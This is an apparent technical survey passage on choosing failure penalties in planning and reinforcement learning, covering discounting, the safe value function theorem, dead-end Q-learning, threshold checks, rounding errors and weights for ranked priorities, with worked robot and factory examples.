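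Roche and colleagues tested the method on nine tireworld maps and seven river maps, each with at least 1,000 states. In the river problem, an agent can cross by a safe bridge or through water that may carry it over a waterfall. They compared SCC-SSP with S3P, and with a constrained decision process with both a required success probability and a penalty for failure. For each of 20 required probabilities, they tried penalties of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept the best result.

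On the tireworld maps, SCC-SSP lowered the conditional cost by an average of 10% to 23% relative to S3P, while the penalty method lowered it by at most 7%. On the river maps, the average reductions were 23% to 50% for SCC-SSP and 0% to 40% for the penalty method. On one river map with a strong current, the penalty method did not lower the cost at any required probability, while SCC-SSP lowered it by up to 45%. SCC-SSP solved every problem in under five seconds, although copying the states increased their number from 3,300 to about 1.5 million on the largest map.

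Roche and colleagues acknowledge that, of the three methods, only SCC-SSP minimises the quantity these comparisons measure. The results therefore show how much the choice of criterion matters when only successful runs count. The savings over S3P also come partly from accepting more failures. Lowering the required success probability cannot raise the best conditional cost, so the largest savings, about 60%, occur at the lowest permitted success probability.

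## Failure penalties with discounting and in reinforcement learning

The threshold formula assumes that the penalty for a failure is D no matter when it happens, but reinforcement learning usually discounts the future. A reward or penalty t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A penalty of 100 ten steps from now counts for about 35 if γ is 0.9, and less than 0.1 if γ is 0.5.

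Discounting keeps total costs finite. At γ = 0.9, a dead end that costs 1 per step forever has a total cost of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so an agent can compare policies that may end there without a separate penalty. But Pereira and de Barros observe that, although learning without discounting may diverge when the goal is unreachable from some states, discounting can make the agent worse at reaching the goal.

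With discounting, the best policy can be one that never reaches the goal, even when there are no obstacles. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row. The five moves from the first position to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and staying at the start costs 1 per step. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and staying forever has infinite cost. At γ = 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and staying forever costs 10, so the best policy is to stay. At γ = 0.95, reaching the goal costs 13.1 and staying forever costs 20, so the best policy is to go to the goal.

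### Early and late failures

When every policy has some risk, discounting can make the agent choose the riskier one however large the penalty D is. Suppose one route fails at once with probability 0.01, and another fails after ten steps with probability 0.02. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected penalties are 0.01·D and 0.02 × 0.349·D ≈ 0.007·D. Raising D multiplies both by the same factor, so when D is very large the agent chooses the route that fails twice as often. Discounting less fixes this, because the later failure has the larger expected penalty once γ exceeds about 0.933.

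A discount factor close to 1 can replace the penalty. Suppose the robot at the loading dock earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the office and nothing otherwise, discounted by a factor γ for every minute. The landing route is worth 0.5γ⁴, and the corridor, with its sticking door, is worth 0.99γ⁹/(2 − γ). At γ = 0.8 the values are 0.20 and 0.11, so the robot crosses the landing. At γ = 0.95 they are 0.41 and 0.59, so it takes the corridor. The choice changes at about γ = 0.89.

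*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a general version for tasks of limited length that end in a pass or a fail, such as a language model's attempts at problems with checkable answers. If the agent chooses among finitely many policies, some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, and it has the highest success probability and, among the policies that tie, the fewest steps on successful runs. The reason is that for γ = 1 − ε, with ε small, a policy's value is roughly

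success probability × (1 − ε × average length of a successful run).

This is the special case of the lexicographic criterion with conditional cost in which every step costs the same. A finite penalty cannot, in general, match the conditional-cost version.

Another way to handle late failures is to increase the penalty over time. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that tracks how much of a safety budget the agent has used. When the agent exceeds the budget, the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the total safety cost so far, then penalises each further cost as it arises. It divides these penalties by γᵗ, which cancels the discount. The penalties can become awkwardly large. At γ = 0.9, a breach at step 100 requires a penalty about 38,000 times the penalty for the same breach at the start.

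### The safe value function theorem

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough under discounting if the agent can avoid failure altogether. The condition matters because discounted risk is zero exactly when undiscounted risk is zero, but discounting can change which of two positive risks is larger.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assumes that every action has a deterministic result. Even so, failure can become unavoidable before it happens. The paper gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop in time. Control theorists call the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever the viability kernel. From any state outside it, which we can call doomed, every policy eventually fails.

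Massiani and colleagues compare two problems that start inside the kernel. In the constrained problem, the agent maximises its discounted reward using only policies that never fail from any state in the kernel. In the penalised problem, it may use any policy but loses D on failure, so a failure at step t subtracts γᵗ·D from its total. They prove that when D exceeds some finite value, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is also optimal for the constrained one.

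The proof needs a limit T on the number of steps between entering a doomed state and failing. Without one, the agent could put off failure until the discount had made any given penalty negligible. If the problem has finitely many states, T is at most the number of doomed states, because a run through doomed states can't visit the same state twice. If it could, the agent could repeat the loop forever and never fail.

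The first step is to bound what a doomed state can be worth. If R is the highest reward available there, the agent collects at most R at each step up to and including the failure, and the penalty counts for at least γᵀ·D. The value of a doomed state is therefore at most

R·(1 + γ + … + γᵀ) − γᵀ·D,

which falls without limit as D grows. The value of a state in the kernel does not, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty. Let V_min be the lowest value that any state in the kernel has in the constrained problem.

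Next, compare an action that leads to a doomed state or straight to failure with an action that keeps the agent in the kernel. Let r_out be the highest reward for an action of the first kind and r_in the lowest reward for one of the second. Staying is better than leaving whenever

r_out + γ·(highest value of a doomed state) < r_in + γ·V_min.

If a policy fails from a state in the kernel, there is a last moment at which the agent is still in the kernel. A policy that copies it up to that moment and then acts safely earns the same rewards before and a higher total afterwards, so the failing policy is not optimal. Every optimal policy is therefore safe. Since safe policies never incur the penalty, the best of them is the one that collects the most reward, and raising D further does not change which policies are optimal.

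Putting the bound into the inequality and solving for D gives the sufficient penalty:

D > [ R·(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ.

### How large the threshold is

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a doomed agent fails within ten steps. Then R and r_out are at most 1, and r_in and V_min are at least 0. At γ = 0.9, the terms in the brackets are 6.86 and 1.11, and dividing their sum by 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 gives 22.9. At γ = 0.5, their sum is almost exactly 4, and dividing by 0.5¹⁰ multiplies it by 1,024.

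| Discount factor | Weight of a penalty ten steps away | Sufficient penalty if T = 10 | Sufficient penalty if T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 22.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 4,095 | 15 |

The last column illustrates advice from Massiani and colleagues to penalise the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another. A designer who penalises the robot for going over the edge, rather than for hitting the ground, needs a much smaller penalty but has to know where the edge is.

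The threshold also depends on the ordinary rewards. If every safe step earns at least 0.5, V_min is at least 5 at γ = 0.9, and the sufficient penalty for T = 10 falls from 22.9 to 6.9. Rewards can also raise the threshold, as Massiani and colleagues show at γ = 0.6 with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward is for holding the correct orbit, any positive penalty is enough. When the satellite earns 1 for being near the right height at any speed, it can earn rewards on its way to a crash, and the penalty has to reach 111. With a reward function that subtracts for speed and fuel use, safe states can have low values, and the penalty has to be at least 136.

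Less discounting usually lowers the threshold, but not always. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot at the edge of a shelf can either drive to the far end or fall off. Driving takes five units of time, with a reward of −1 per unit, while falling takes one unit, with a reward of 1. Without discounting, the total reward is 6 higher for falling than for driving, so the threshold is 6. In continuous time, a horizon τ replaces γ, and a reward t units away counts for e^(−t/τ) of its size. The threshold is about 59 at τ = 0.2, because the penalty comes at impact, when it is heavily discounted. It drops to a minimum of about 4.2 near τ = 1.5 and then rises towards 6, because less discounting also gives more weight to the negative rewards of the long drive. The formula gives the exact threshold here, but in general it gives only an upper bound.

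### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers deterministic problems in which the agent starts in the kernel. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to random disturbances if the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbances are. The robot without a lift cannot do this. The restriction matters because, as the comparison of early and late failures shows, there may be no large enough penalty when risk is unavoidable and costs are discounted.

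The limit on the time to failure is a stronger assumption for continuous motion, because many smooth models imply that an inevitable failure can take arbitrarily long. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are wrong near the boundary, and they cite a study of landing honeybees. The bees slow down in a way that, in theory, would keep them from ever touching the surface, but they land because they stretch out their legs. A common model of two-legged walking has a similar flaw, since it allows some robots that are bound to fall to take infinitely many steps first.

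Even where the assumptions hold, a designer can seldom calculate the threshold. Doing so requires knowing the longest time to failure and the lowest value of a safe state, and a designer who knew both would already know most of the solution.

### Agents that learn a model

An agent that does not know the effects of its actions can estimate them from experience and plan with the estimates. Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty for such an agent. They charge C at every step after a failure, for ever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). If every doomed state leads to failure within H steps, whatever the agent does, they require

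C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards.

The exponent should be H + 1, because the proof leaves out the step in which the agent enters the doomed state. Suppose that a risky action earns 1 and the next action earns another 1 but then causes a failure, so H is 1. The safe alternative always earns 0. At γ = 0.5, the stated condition is C > 1, but the risky action is worth 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 × 2C, which is positive until C reaches 3. With the corrected exponent, the earlier example requires single penalties of 21.9 at γ = 0.9 and 4,094 at γ = 0.5. These are 1 below the figures from the safe value function theorem, which also allows a reward at the moment of failure. At γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, the correction raises the required penalty by only about a tenth for rewards between 0 and 1.

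To allow for errors in the learned model, Thomas and colleagues let it predict a set of possible next states. The model is calibrated if the set always contains the true one. The agent assumes the worst state in each set, so its estimates of value are never too high. Thomas and colleagues prove that if some action's estimated value is at least the value of earning r_min for ever, the action with the highest estimate is safe. Far from the agent's experience, the sets have to be large, so there may be no action that passes this test.

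Their practical algorithm departs from the theorem. It uses several neural networks to predict ten steps ahead and averages their predictions, because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. On four simulated robots, it achieved similar or better rewards than earlier model-free safe learning methods, with far fewer failures. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) instead increases the predicted cost of an action when the model is uncertain about it, and adjusts the size of this increase according to the costs the agent actually incurs.

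Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to actions with random results, which has the same problem as penalties for a tolerated level of risk. They count an action as safe if its failure probability can be kept below p, and assume that any other action fails within H steps with probability at least q. A large penalty favours the safe action only if q·γᴴ is greater than p, since the safe action may incur the penalty with a probability close to p. But they remark that q cannot exceed p, so no finite penalty C satisfies their inequality. The method needs a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions.

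### Failures that the agent has not seen

A learner without a model learns about failures only by experiencing them. Suppose the robot can take the corridor or the 30-minute lift, which never fails, and the penalty is 4,000 minutes, twice the threshold of 2,000. The corridor's expected cost is 10 + 0.01 × 4,000 = 50 minutes, so the lift is better. But the robot has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of making 100 trips down the corridor without slipping. If that happens, the average cost it observes for the corridor is about 10 minutes, so it prefers the corridor. Raising the penalty to four million minutes would make no difference, because the average includes no failures.

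When failures do occur, a large penalty makes differences in ordinary costs hard to measure. At a penalty of 4,000, the cost of a trip down the corridor has a standard deviation of about 400 minutes, almost all of it from the rare slips. The robot needs roughly 160,000 trips to measure the average to within about a minute, which would let it detect that one corridor policy wastes three minutes at the door. The number of trips grows with the square of the penalty, so at 40,000 it is about 16 million. *CSPO* (2026) describes the same effect in deep reinforcement learning, where large penalty coefficients make the estimated direction of improvement noisier and can lead to overly conservative behaviour.

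Experiments show this trade-off. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to cross a small grid beside a lava pool, while random moves replaced a quarter of its own. The agent learned unsafe policies when penalties were small and took longer to settle on a policy when they were large. When Thomas and colleagues raised C, their simulated robots failed less often but learned their tasks more slowly. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although in theory any larger one gives the same policy.

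Designers often choose a round number for the failure penalty. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a small car to get out of narrow dead ends with a reward of 500 for escaping, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. These values were chosen so that safety clearly outweighs the small rewards for driving, which include one for moving at all, to discourage the car from freezing.

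### Almost optimal is not almost safe

The theorem describes exactly optimal policies, but with discounting, nearly optimal policies can be very dangerous. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 100, more than four times the sufficient amount. A policy that earns the full reward for 100 steps and then fails for certain loses less than 0.003 compared with a safe policy worth 10. An algorithm that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore return the failing policy. Without discounting, a larger penalty bounded the excess risk of nearly optimal policies. With discounting, the penalty needed to rule out a failure at step t, at a given tolerance, grows in proportion to 1/γᵗ.

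Many learning algorithms, including that of Thomas and colleagues, add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing actions unpredictably so that it keeps exploring. They therefore do not aim for the exact optimum. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the theorem of Massiani and colleagues to this case, but with a weaker conclusion. A large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe only up to a margin, which the designer can set as low as desired. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action worth 0 and a shortcut worth 1 minus a discounted penalty P. With a bonus of weight one, it takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(P−1)). This probability is 1.8% when P is 5 and 0.012% when P is 10, and it stays above zero for any finite P.

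The proof relies on the penalty lowering the values of doomed states without changing those of safe states. A neural network computes all its values from the same parameters, so a large penalty for failure can also distort its estimates for safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the values.

### Finite-Penalty Q-learning

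For problems with dead ends, a learner can use the capped equation of Kolobov and colleagues without discounting. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected cost of taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the observed cost plus the best estimate in the next state s′. With the cap, this target becomes

cost + min { D, lowest Q(s′, a′) over actions a′ }.

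The cap stops the estimates for dead ends from growing for ever, but the agent has to stay in the dead end while they rise. At the bottom of the stairs, where every minute costs 1, an estimate that starts at 0 increases by η per minute until it reaches D. If η is 0.1, this takes 200 minutes for a penalty of 20 and about two weeks for a penalty of 2,000. Delgado Polar, de Barros and colleagues note in *Dead-End Discovery and Secure Exploration via Large Language Models* that learning may take prohibitively many steps when dead ends don't end the run, and they use language models to discover dead ends.

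Pereira and de Barros propose Finite-Penalty Q-learning and a model-based algorithm, Dual Dyna-Q, for these problems. Dyna-Q algorithms learn from both real steps and steps simulated with a learned model, so a robot can raise its estimate for the stairwell without spending the time there. They tested both algorithms on grid navigation and on planning problems written in Probabilistic PDDL, a standard language for describing such tasks. Both algorithms reached the goal reliably while keeping costs low, and in problems with dead ends they significantly outperformed standard model-free learners and learners that discount.

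### Penalties and constraints in learning

The main alternative is to set a limit on a separate safety cost. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that a single well-chosen penalty can do better. For problems with random results and no discounting, they prove that a penalty leads to the lowest possible failure probability if it exceeds

(highest reward − lowest reward) × longest expected run / smallest difference in risk,

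where the last term compares policies whose risks differ. The bound has the same form as the one in Kolobov's dissertation, a range of possible totals divided by a gap in risk.

An agent can't easily measure that gap while learning, so the algorithm leaves it out. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty, which grows as failures push the lowest value down. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target among hazards, and any collision ended the run. Under two constrained algorithms, the robot still collided relatively often, even with the limit on safety costs set to zero. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but also lowered rewards. This is good evidence that constraints do not guarantee safety in practice, though it comes from one family of simulated tasks.

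Some newer methods act before the agent breaks a limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises most penalties for starting only after a violation, and introduces one that increases gradually beforehand. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a minimum probability of reaching the goal without entering a forbidden region. Its method minimises cost in states where the agent can meet this requirement, and prioritises raising the probability in other states.

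A penalty coefficient also has to be interpreted together with the cost it multiplies. In experiments on a grid with holes, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) finds that the coefficient has to rise when the designer assigns a smaller cost to a hole. Theory had suggested that the coefficient would depend mainly on the required accuracy of the solution.

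Infinite penalties are still studied. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, analyses a penalty of n for exceeding a budget as n goes to infinity. If the optimal policy in the limit has a finite value, it stays within the budget with probability one. If no policy can do that, every policy scores minus infinity. The paper treats the first case as the normal one, because a designer can set the budget so that some existing correct answers meet it. But a language model that samples its words usually gives every possible word a probability above zero. If any sequence of words exceeds the budget, the model has some chance of producing it, and its expected score in the limit is minus infinity however small that chance is.

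## Choosing a penalty and checking that it is large enough

Computing D\* requires comparing the safest policy with every riskier one. This takes a minute for a factory with three workers, but no planner can do it for 2¹⁰⁰ policies. Kolobov and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, though they typically found it easy to guess one by inspecting the problem. Instead of guessing, a planner who knows the model's probabilities can search for a penalty and then prove that the resulting policy is the right one.

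### Bounding the threshold in advance

The sufficient penalty in Kolobov's dissertation is the range of running costs divided by the smallest nonzero gap between a policy's failure probability and the lowest achievable one. A planner can often bound the running costs, but finding that gap would mean going through the policies again.

The gap in failure probability has a lower bound that can be calculated. Suppose a model has n states besides the goal and the dead ends, and every transition probability is a whole number of percent. Each policy's failure probability is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 100ⁿ, and two different such fractions are at least 1/100²ⁿ apart. With ten states, the gap is at least 10⁻⁴⁰. If running costs lie between 0 and 30 minutes, a penalty of 3 × 10⁴¹ minutes is certainly large enough.

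The true threshold may be far smaller than the bound, even when the smallest gap in failure probability is tiny. Suppose the robot's route has ten doors, each of which jams 1% of the time, and the robot reaches a certain junction only if all ten jam. One exit from the junction is a minute shorter than the other but adds a 50% chance of a fall. Two policies that differ only at the junction have failure probabilities 5 × 10⁻²¹ apart, so the bound is at least 6 × 10²¹ minutes. But the shorter exit saves only 10⁻²⁰ minutes per run on average, because the robot almost never reaches the junction. For this pair of policies, the ratio of saving to added risk is 2 minutes. The bound is so large because it divides the largest possible saving by the gap between two policies whose actual difference in time is very small.

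### Doubling the penalty until the policy passes a check

The planner can instead start with a low penalty D, solve the problem, and calculate the failure probability f(π) of the resulting policy π. If f(π) equals f_min, the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves, the planner stops. Otherwise, the planner doubles D and solves again.

A policy that passes this check is lexicographically optimal, with running cost as the second stage. If π minimises c + D·f and f(π) = f_min, then for every policy π′ that also has f(π′) = f_min,

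c(π) + D·f_min ≤ c(π′) + D·f_min, so c(π) ≤ c(π′).

The proof doesn't use D\* or require a finite number of policies, but it does depend on the tie-breaking rule. For policies A and B in the earlier table, A passes at every penalty above 10, although B has the lower conditional cost.

For the robot in the building with the 30-minute lift, D\* is 2,000 minutes. If the penalty starts at 20 and doubles each round, the planner chooses the corridor policy seven times in a row. At 1,280 minutes the corridor's total is 22.8 and the lift's is 30. At 2,560 the corridor's total is 35.6, so the planner chooses the lift, which never fails. The last penalty to fail the check can't be above D\*, so a search that starts below D\* ends at no more than twice D\*. Raising the penalty never lowers the least expected cost of any state, so the results of one round can serve as the optimistic estimates that heuristic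 search needs for the next.

Raising the penalty until the policy stops changing is an unreliable way to find one that is large enough. A factory that starts with a penalty of $200 and keeps doubling it will choose the robot at every step through $6,400 and switch to the human only at $12,800.

The check requires f_min, which comes from the first stage of the lexicographic method. A planner who has completed that stage could delete the riskier actions and go straight to the second. The search is more attractive when a linear program or a known property of the problem gives f_min for the starting state alone. It is most attractive when the policy it finds never fails, because no policy can fail less often. In a finite model, the planner can confirm this by checking that every state the policy can reach has a path to the goal under the same policy. Kolobov and colleagues found that the lexicographic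 method was slowest, relative to the finite-penalty method, on problems where such a policy exists.

Errors in the first stage also affect the check. If a loop makes the planner calculate that the robot without a lift can reach the office with certainty, no policy will ever pass, and the penalty will keep doubling forever. If the first stage stops too soon and puts the best goal probability at 0.45 instead of 0.5, a policy that succeeds 47% of the time will pass. A policy that succeeds more often than the calculated best is a sure sign that the first stage set that value too low.

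Rounding also makes exact equality an unreliable test on a computer. The planner can instead accept the policy π with the lowest total if f(π) ≤ f_min + δ for some small δ. Because π has the lowest total, c(π) + D·f(π) is at most c(lex) + D·f_min. Since f(π) is at least f_min, c(π) is at most c(lex). The accepted policy is therefore at most δ riskier than the lexicographic optimum and costs no more.

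### Bounding the risk without the first stage

The same inequality gives a guarantee to a planner who doesn't know f_min. If the lexicographic optimum costs at most C, then

f(π) − f_min ≤ (C − c(π)) / D.

Suppose the building's manager is sure that the safest way to deliver the parcel takes an hour or less on average. At a penalty of 1,280 minutes, the corridor policy takes 10 minutes on average, so it is at most (60 − 10) / 1,280, or 3.9 percentage points, riskier than the safest policy. The actual difference is one percentage point. The manager can also choose a penalty in advance to keep the excess risk below 0.001. A penalty of 60 / 0.001 = 60,000 minutes is enough, whatever the policies are. This keeps any extra risk small but doesn't guarantee that the robot takes the safest route.

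### Reading the threshold off a lexicographic solution

Sometimes a planner has the lexicographic solution and still wants a penalty, perhaps to build it into the reward of a learning robot. The exact threshold then takes one pass over the actions. Let c_lex(s) and f_min(s) be the running cost and failure probability of the lexicographic optimum from state s. For each action a that the first stage deleted, the planner computes

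[ c_lex(s) − cost(s, a) − Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · c_lex(s′) ] / [ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · f_min(s′) − f_min(s) ].

The numerator is what the agent saves by taking the action once and then returning to the lexicographic policy, and the denominator is the risk it adds. Giving up counts as an action. If all costs are positive, the smallest penalty above which the two criteria agree in every state is the largest of these ratios, or zero if none is positive. This follows from Bellman's equation, which implies that a policy is optimal from every state if no single departure from it lowers the total.

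With the lift available, the robot could push the door once and take the lift if the door sticks. This takes 1 + ½ × 8 + ½ × 30 = 20 minutes. It saves 10 minutes and adds ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 to the risk, so the ratio is 2,000 minutes, as before. At the junction behind the ten doors, the ratio is 2 minutes, because both the saving and the added risk are measured from the junction. A problem with 100 states and two actions in each has at most 300 ratios of this kind, counting the option to give up.

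### How well guesses have worked

The 21 problems on which a penalty of 500 was enough came from two planning competitions, six from Exploding Blocks World and fifteen from a domain called Drive. In most of them, the agent can't be sure of avoiding dead ends. Kolobov and colleagues looked at each problem and looked for an intuitive value that would be easy to justify. They knew that 500 was enough because they had also solved every problem with the slower lexicographic method. Someone who uses a penalty to avoid running that method can't confirm the penalty this way.

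They lost little time by guessing high, even with a penalty of 500 million. Guessing low is more dangerous because the result doesn't show that the penalty was too small. If the factory's planner guesses $5,000, the program returns a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, without indicating that another policy would succeed 95% of the time.

### Choosing a penalty for a required success probability

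A planner who only wants to keep the failure probability at or below some limit f_th, which is higher than f_min, can use a similar bound. Let c_min be the lowest running cost of any policy. A policy that breaks the limit has a total above c_min + D·f_th, so it loses to the lexicographic optimum whenever

D ≥ (c(lex) − c_min) / (f_th − f_min).

In the factory, leaving the job undone costs nothing, so c_min is zero. For a limit of 12%, the penalty is 500 / 0.07 ≈ 7,143 dollars, and the factory uses the robot. For a limit of 10%, the penalty is 500 / 0.05 = 10,000 dollars, and the factory uses the human, although the robot would have met the limit at a fifth of the cost. The bound always keeps the risk within the limit but can be too cautious.

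Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, use this kind of reasoning to set a reward for success. They use GUBS, a criterion by Freire and Delgado. It gives each run a utility u(C), which falls as the run's total cost C rises, and adds a bonus K if the run reaches the goal. A bonus for success has the same effect as an equal penalty for failure. The function u must stay between U_min and U_max, and a failed run, whose cost grows forever, gets U_min.

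If K is greater than U_max − U_min, every successful run has a higher utility than every failed one, but this isn't enough to put safety first. A factory with a penalty of $600 prefers any success to any failure, since no worker costs more than $500, yet it still chooses the robot over the more reliable human. The factory would choose the human only if the penalty, multiplied by the small difference in their failure probabilities, exceeded the saving from using the robot.

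Let P\* be the highest goal probability and P_th the required one. Let U_L be the average utility of the lexicographic optimum over its successful runs, leaving out the bonus, and U_E the highest such average that any policy achieves. Roche and colleagues prove that every optimal policy meets the requirement if

K > [ P_th · (U_E − U_min) − P\* · (U_L − U_min) ] / (P\* − P_th).

In the proof, a policy that succeeds less often than required has a value below U_min + P_th · (U_E + K − U_min), and the lexicographic optimum has the value U_min + P\* · (U_L + K − U_min). The formula gives the bonus K at which these two expressions are equal.

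For example, in the three-state problem, the safe action costs 3, while the risky action costs 1 and fails half the time. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C), U_L is about 0.741, U_E is about 0.905 and U_min is 0.

| Required success probability | Sufficient bonus K |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 15.5 |
| 0.999 | 163 |

No bonus is necessary here because the safe action is worth 0.741 without one and the risky action is worth half of 0.905. The formula gives a positive value because it is designed to rule out a hypothetical policy that succeeds almost as often as required and has the same low cost as the risky action. As the requirement approaches the highest achievable probability, the sufficient bonus grows without limit, so setting the requirement to P\* itself can't produce the lexicographic optimum with this formula.

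The planner also needs P\* and U_L, so it has to solve the lexicographic problem first. Finding U_E would mean solving another problem, and Roche and colleagues replace U_E with the utility of the lowest-cost route to the goal if the agent could choose the outcome of every action. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds this route. Its utility is never lower than U_E, so the guarantee still holds, but the bonus becomes even larger. The resulting policies depend on the cost a run has already accumulated, and the algorithm that computes them needs an exponential utility like the one above.

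Roche and colleagues tested the method on a river 5 columns wide and 15 rows long, with a bridge at the top and a waterfall at the bottom. Each move in the water carries the agent one row towards the waterfall with probability 0.4. They allowed only eastward moves in the water, so a policy is a choice of the row at which to enter, and they could calculate its success probability exactly. Every policy the method produced met the requirement, but was more cautious than the most efficient policy that would have met it.

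The agent also never entered the water at row 14, just below the bridge. Under GUBS, once a run's accumulated cost exceeds a certain threshold, the best way to continue is to follow the lexicographic policy. For requirements above about 0.98, this threshold fell below 12, the agent's accumulated cost on reaching row 14, so the agent continued to the bridge.

In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche and colleagues again derive a goal reward that is sufficient for a required success probability, and they describe the method as a tractable approximation to minimising conditional cost. On Exploding Blocks World and an aircraft-routing problem, it had a significantly lower expected cost than a lexicographic method, and it avoided the bias towards early failure found in methods that let the agent give up without penalty. The formula gives only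 a minimum reward, and Roche and colleagues concede in their paper on conditional cost that the reward has no direct relationship to the success probability a policy actually achieves.

### Penalties so large that ordinary costs disappear

In exact arithmetic, a penalty can't be too large for the lexicographic criterion, but on a computer it can, because totals are rounded. Standard double-precision numbers hold about 16 significant digits. Without the lift, the robot's lowest failure probability is 0.01, so a penalty of 10²⁰ minutes adds 10¹⁸ to the total of every safest policy. Near 10¹⁸, double-precision numbers are 128 apart, so 10¹⁸ + 10 and 10¹⁸ + 13 both round to 10¹⁸. The program then computes the same total for a robot that pushes the door at once and one that first waits three minutes. With single-precision numbers, which hold about seven digits, the same thing happens at a penalty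 of 10¹².

Loose stopping rules cause errors at much smaller penalties. At a penalty of 500 million, the corridor policy has a total of 5,000,010. A program that stops once its total is within a millionth of the minimum may be off by 5 minutes, which is enough to hide the wait.

The check on failure probability doesn't detect this error, because the robot that waits is as safe as the one that doesn't, and the proof assumed that π minimized the total exactly. The planner can detect it by calculating the running cost c(π) separately. If a smaller penalty gives an equally safe policy with a lower running cost, the larger penalty has swamped the ordinary costs. A search by doubling makes this less likely, since it ends at no more than twice the threshold. The problem also largely disappears when some policy never fails, because the safest policies then have an expected penalty of zero.

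### Errors in the probabilities

A policy can pass every check and still be wrong because the model is wrong. The factory's threshold of $8,000 comes from a gap of 0.05 between the robot's and the human's failure rates. If the robot actually fails 6% of the time instead of 10%, the gap is 0.01 and the threshold rises to $400 / 0.01 = $40,000. A factory that had fixed its penalty at $10,000 would switch from the human to the robot after correcting the figure, although the human is still more reliable. The planner therefore has to repeat the check whenever the probabilities change.

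A cautious choice of penalty assumes the smallest gap between the failure rates that is consistent with the data. If the rates of 10% and 5% come from 1,400 jobs by each worker, sampling error makes the gap uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The threshold could then be anywhere from about $5,700 to $13,300, so a penalty above $13,300 is large enough for the whole range. Measuring a gap of one point to within half a point would take about 17,000 jobs by each worker. If the data can't rule out a gap of zero, no finite penalty is large enough for every gap consistent with the data.

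No penalty can correct a model that ranks the risks in the wrong order. If the robot is more reliable than the human but the model ranks them the other way, the lexicographic criterion chooses the human, and so does any penalty above the model's threshold. A hazard that the model omits has a probability of zero, so multiplying it by a larger D still gives zero.

### Weights for three or more priorities

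Many planners have more than two priorities. Suppose the robot's owner wants first to avoid injuring anyone, then to avoid losing the robot down the stairs, and only then to save time. The robot can take one of three routes.

| Route | Chance of injury | Chance of a fall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 0.002 | 0 | 5 |
| Corridor | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Basement | 0.001 | 0.01 | 30 |

The lexicographic choice is the basement, which ties with the corridor on injuries and has fewer falls. To get the same choice from penalties, the owner has to set them from the lowest priority upwards. For the basement to have a lower total than the corridor, the penalty for a fall must exceed (30 − 10) / (0.02 − 0.01) = 2,000 minutes. Suppose the owner sets it at 3,000. Before injuries are counted, the basement's total is then 30 + 0.01 × 3,000 = 60 minutes and the lobby's is 5, so the penalty for an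 injury must exceed (60 − 5) / 0.001 = 55,000 minutes. At 60,000, the totals are 125 for the lobby, 130 for the corridor and 120 for the basement.

Suppose the owner wants to be more careful with the robot and raises the penalty for a fall to 30,000, but doesn't change the penalty for an injury. The basement's total rises to 390 while the lobby's stays at 125, so the robot goes through the lobby, where it is twice as likely to injure someone. With the new penalty for falls, the penalty for injuries would have to exceed (330 − 5) / 0.001 = 325,000 minutes. Raising a lower penalty can raise the threshold for the ones above it.

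Weights can be far smaller when outcomes are certain. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) rank rules for a self-driving car, with no collisions at the top, then lane markings, then alignment with the lane and speed limits. To avoid solving up to 2ᴺ optimization problems to check every combination of N rules, they add up rewards for the rules that a planned path satisfies. Satisfying rule i earns a^(N−i+1), where a is greater than 2. They use a = 2.01, so with six rules the rewards run from about 66 for avoiding a collision down to 2.01 for keeping below the upper speed limit.

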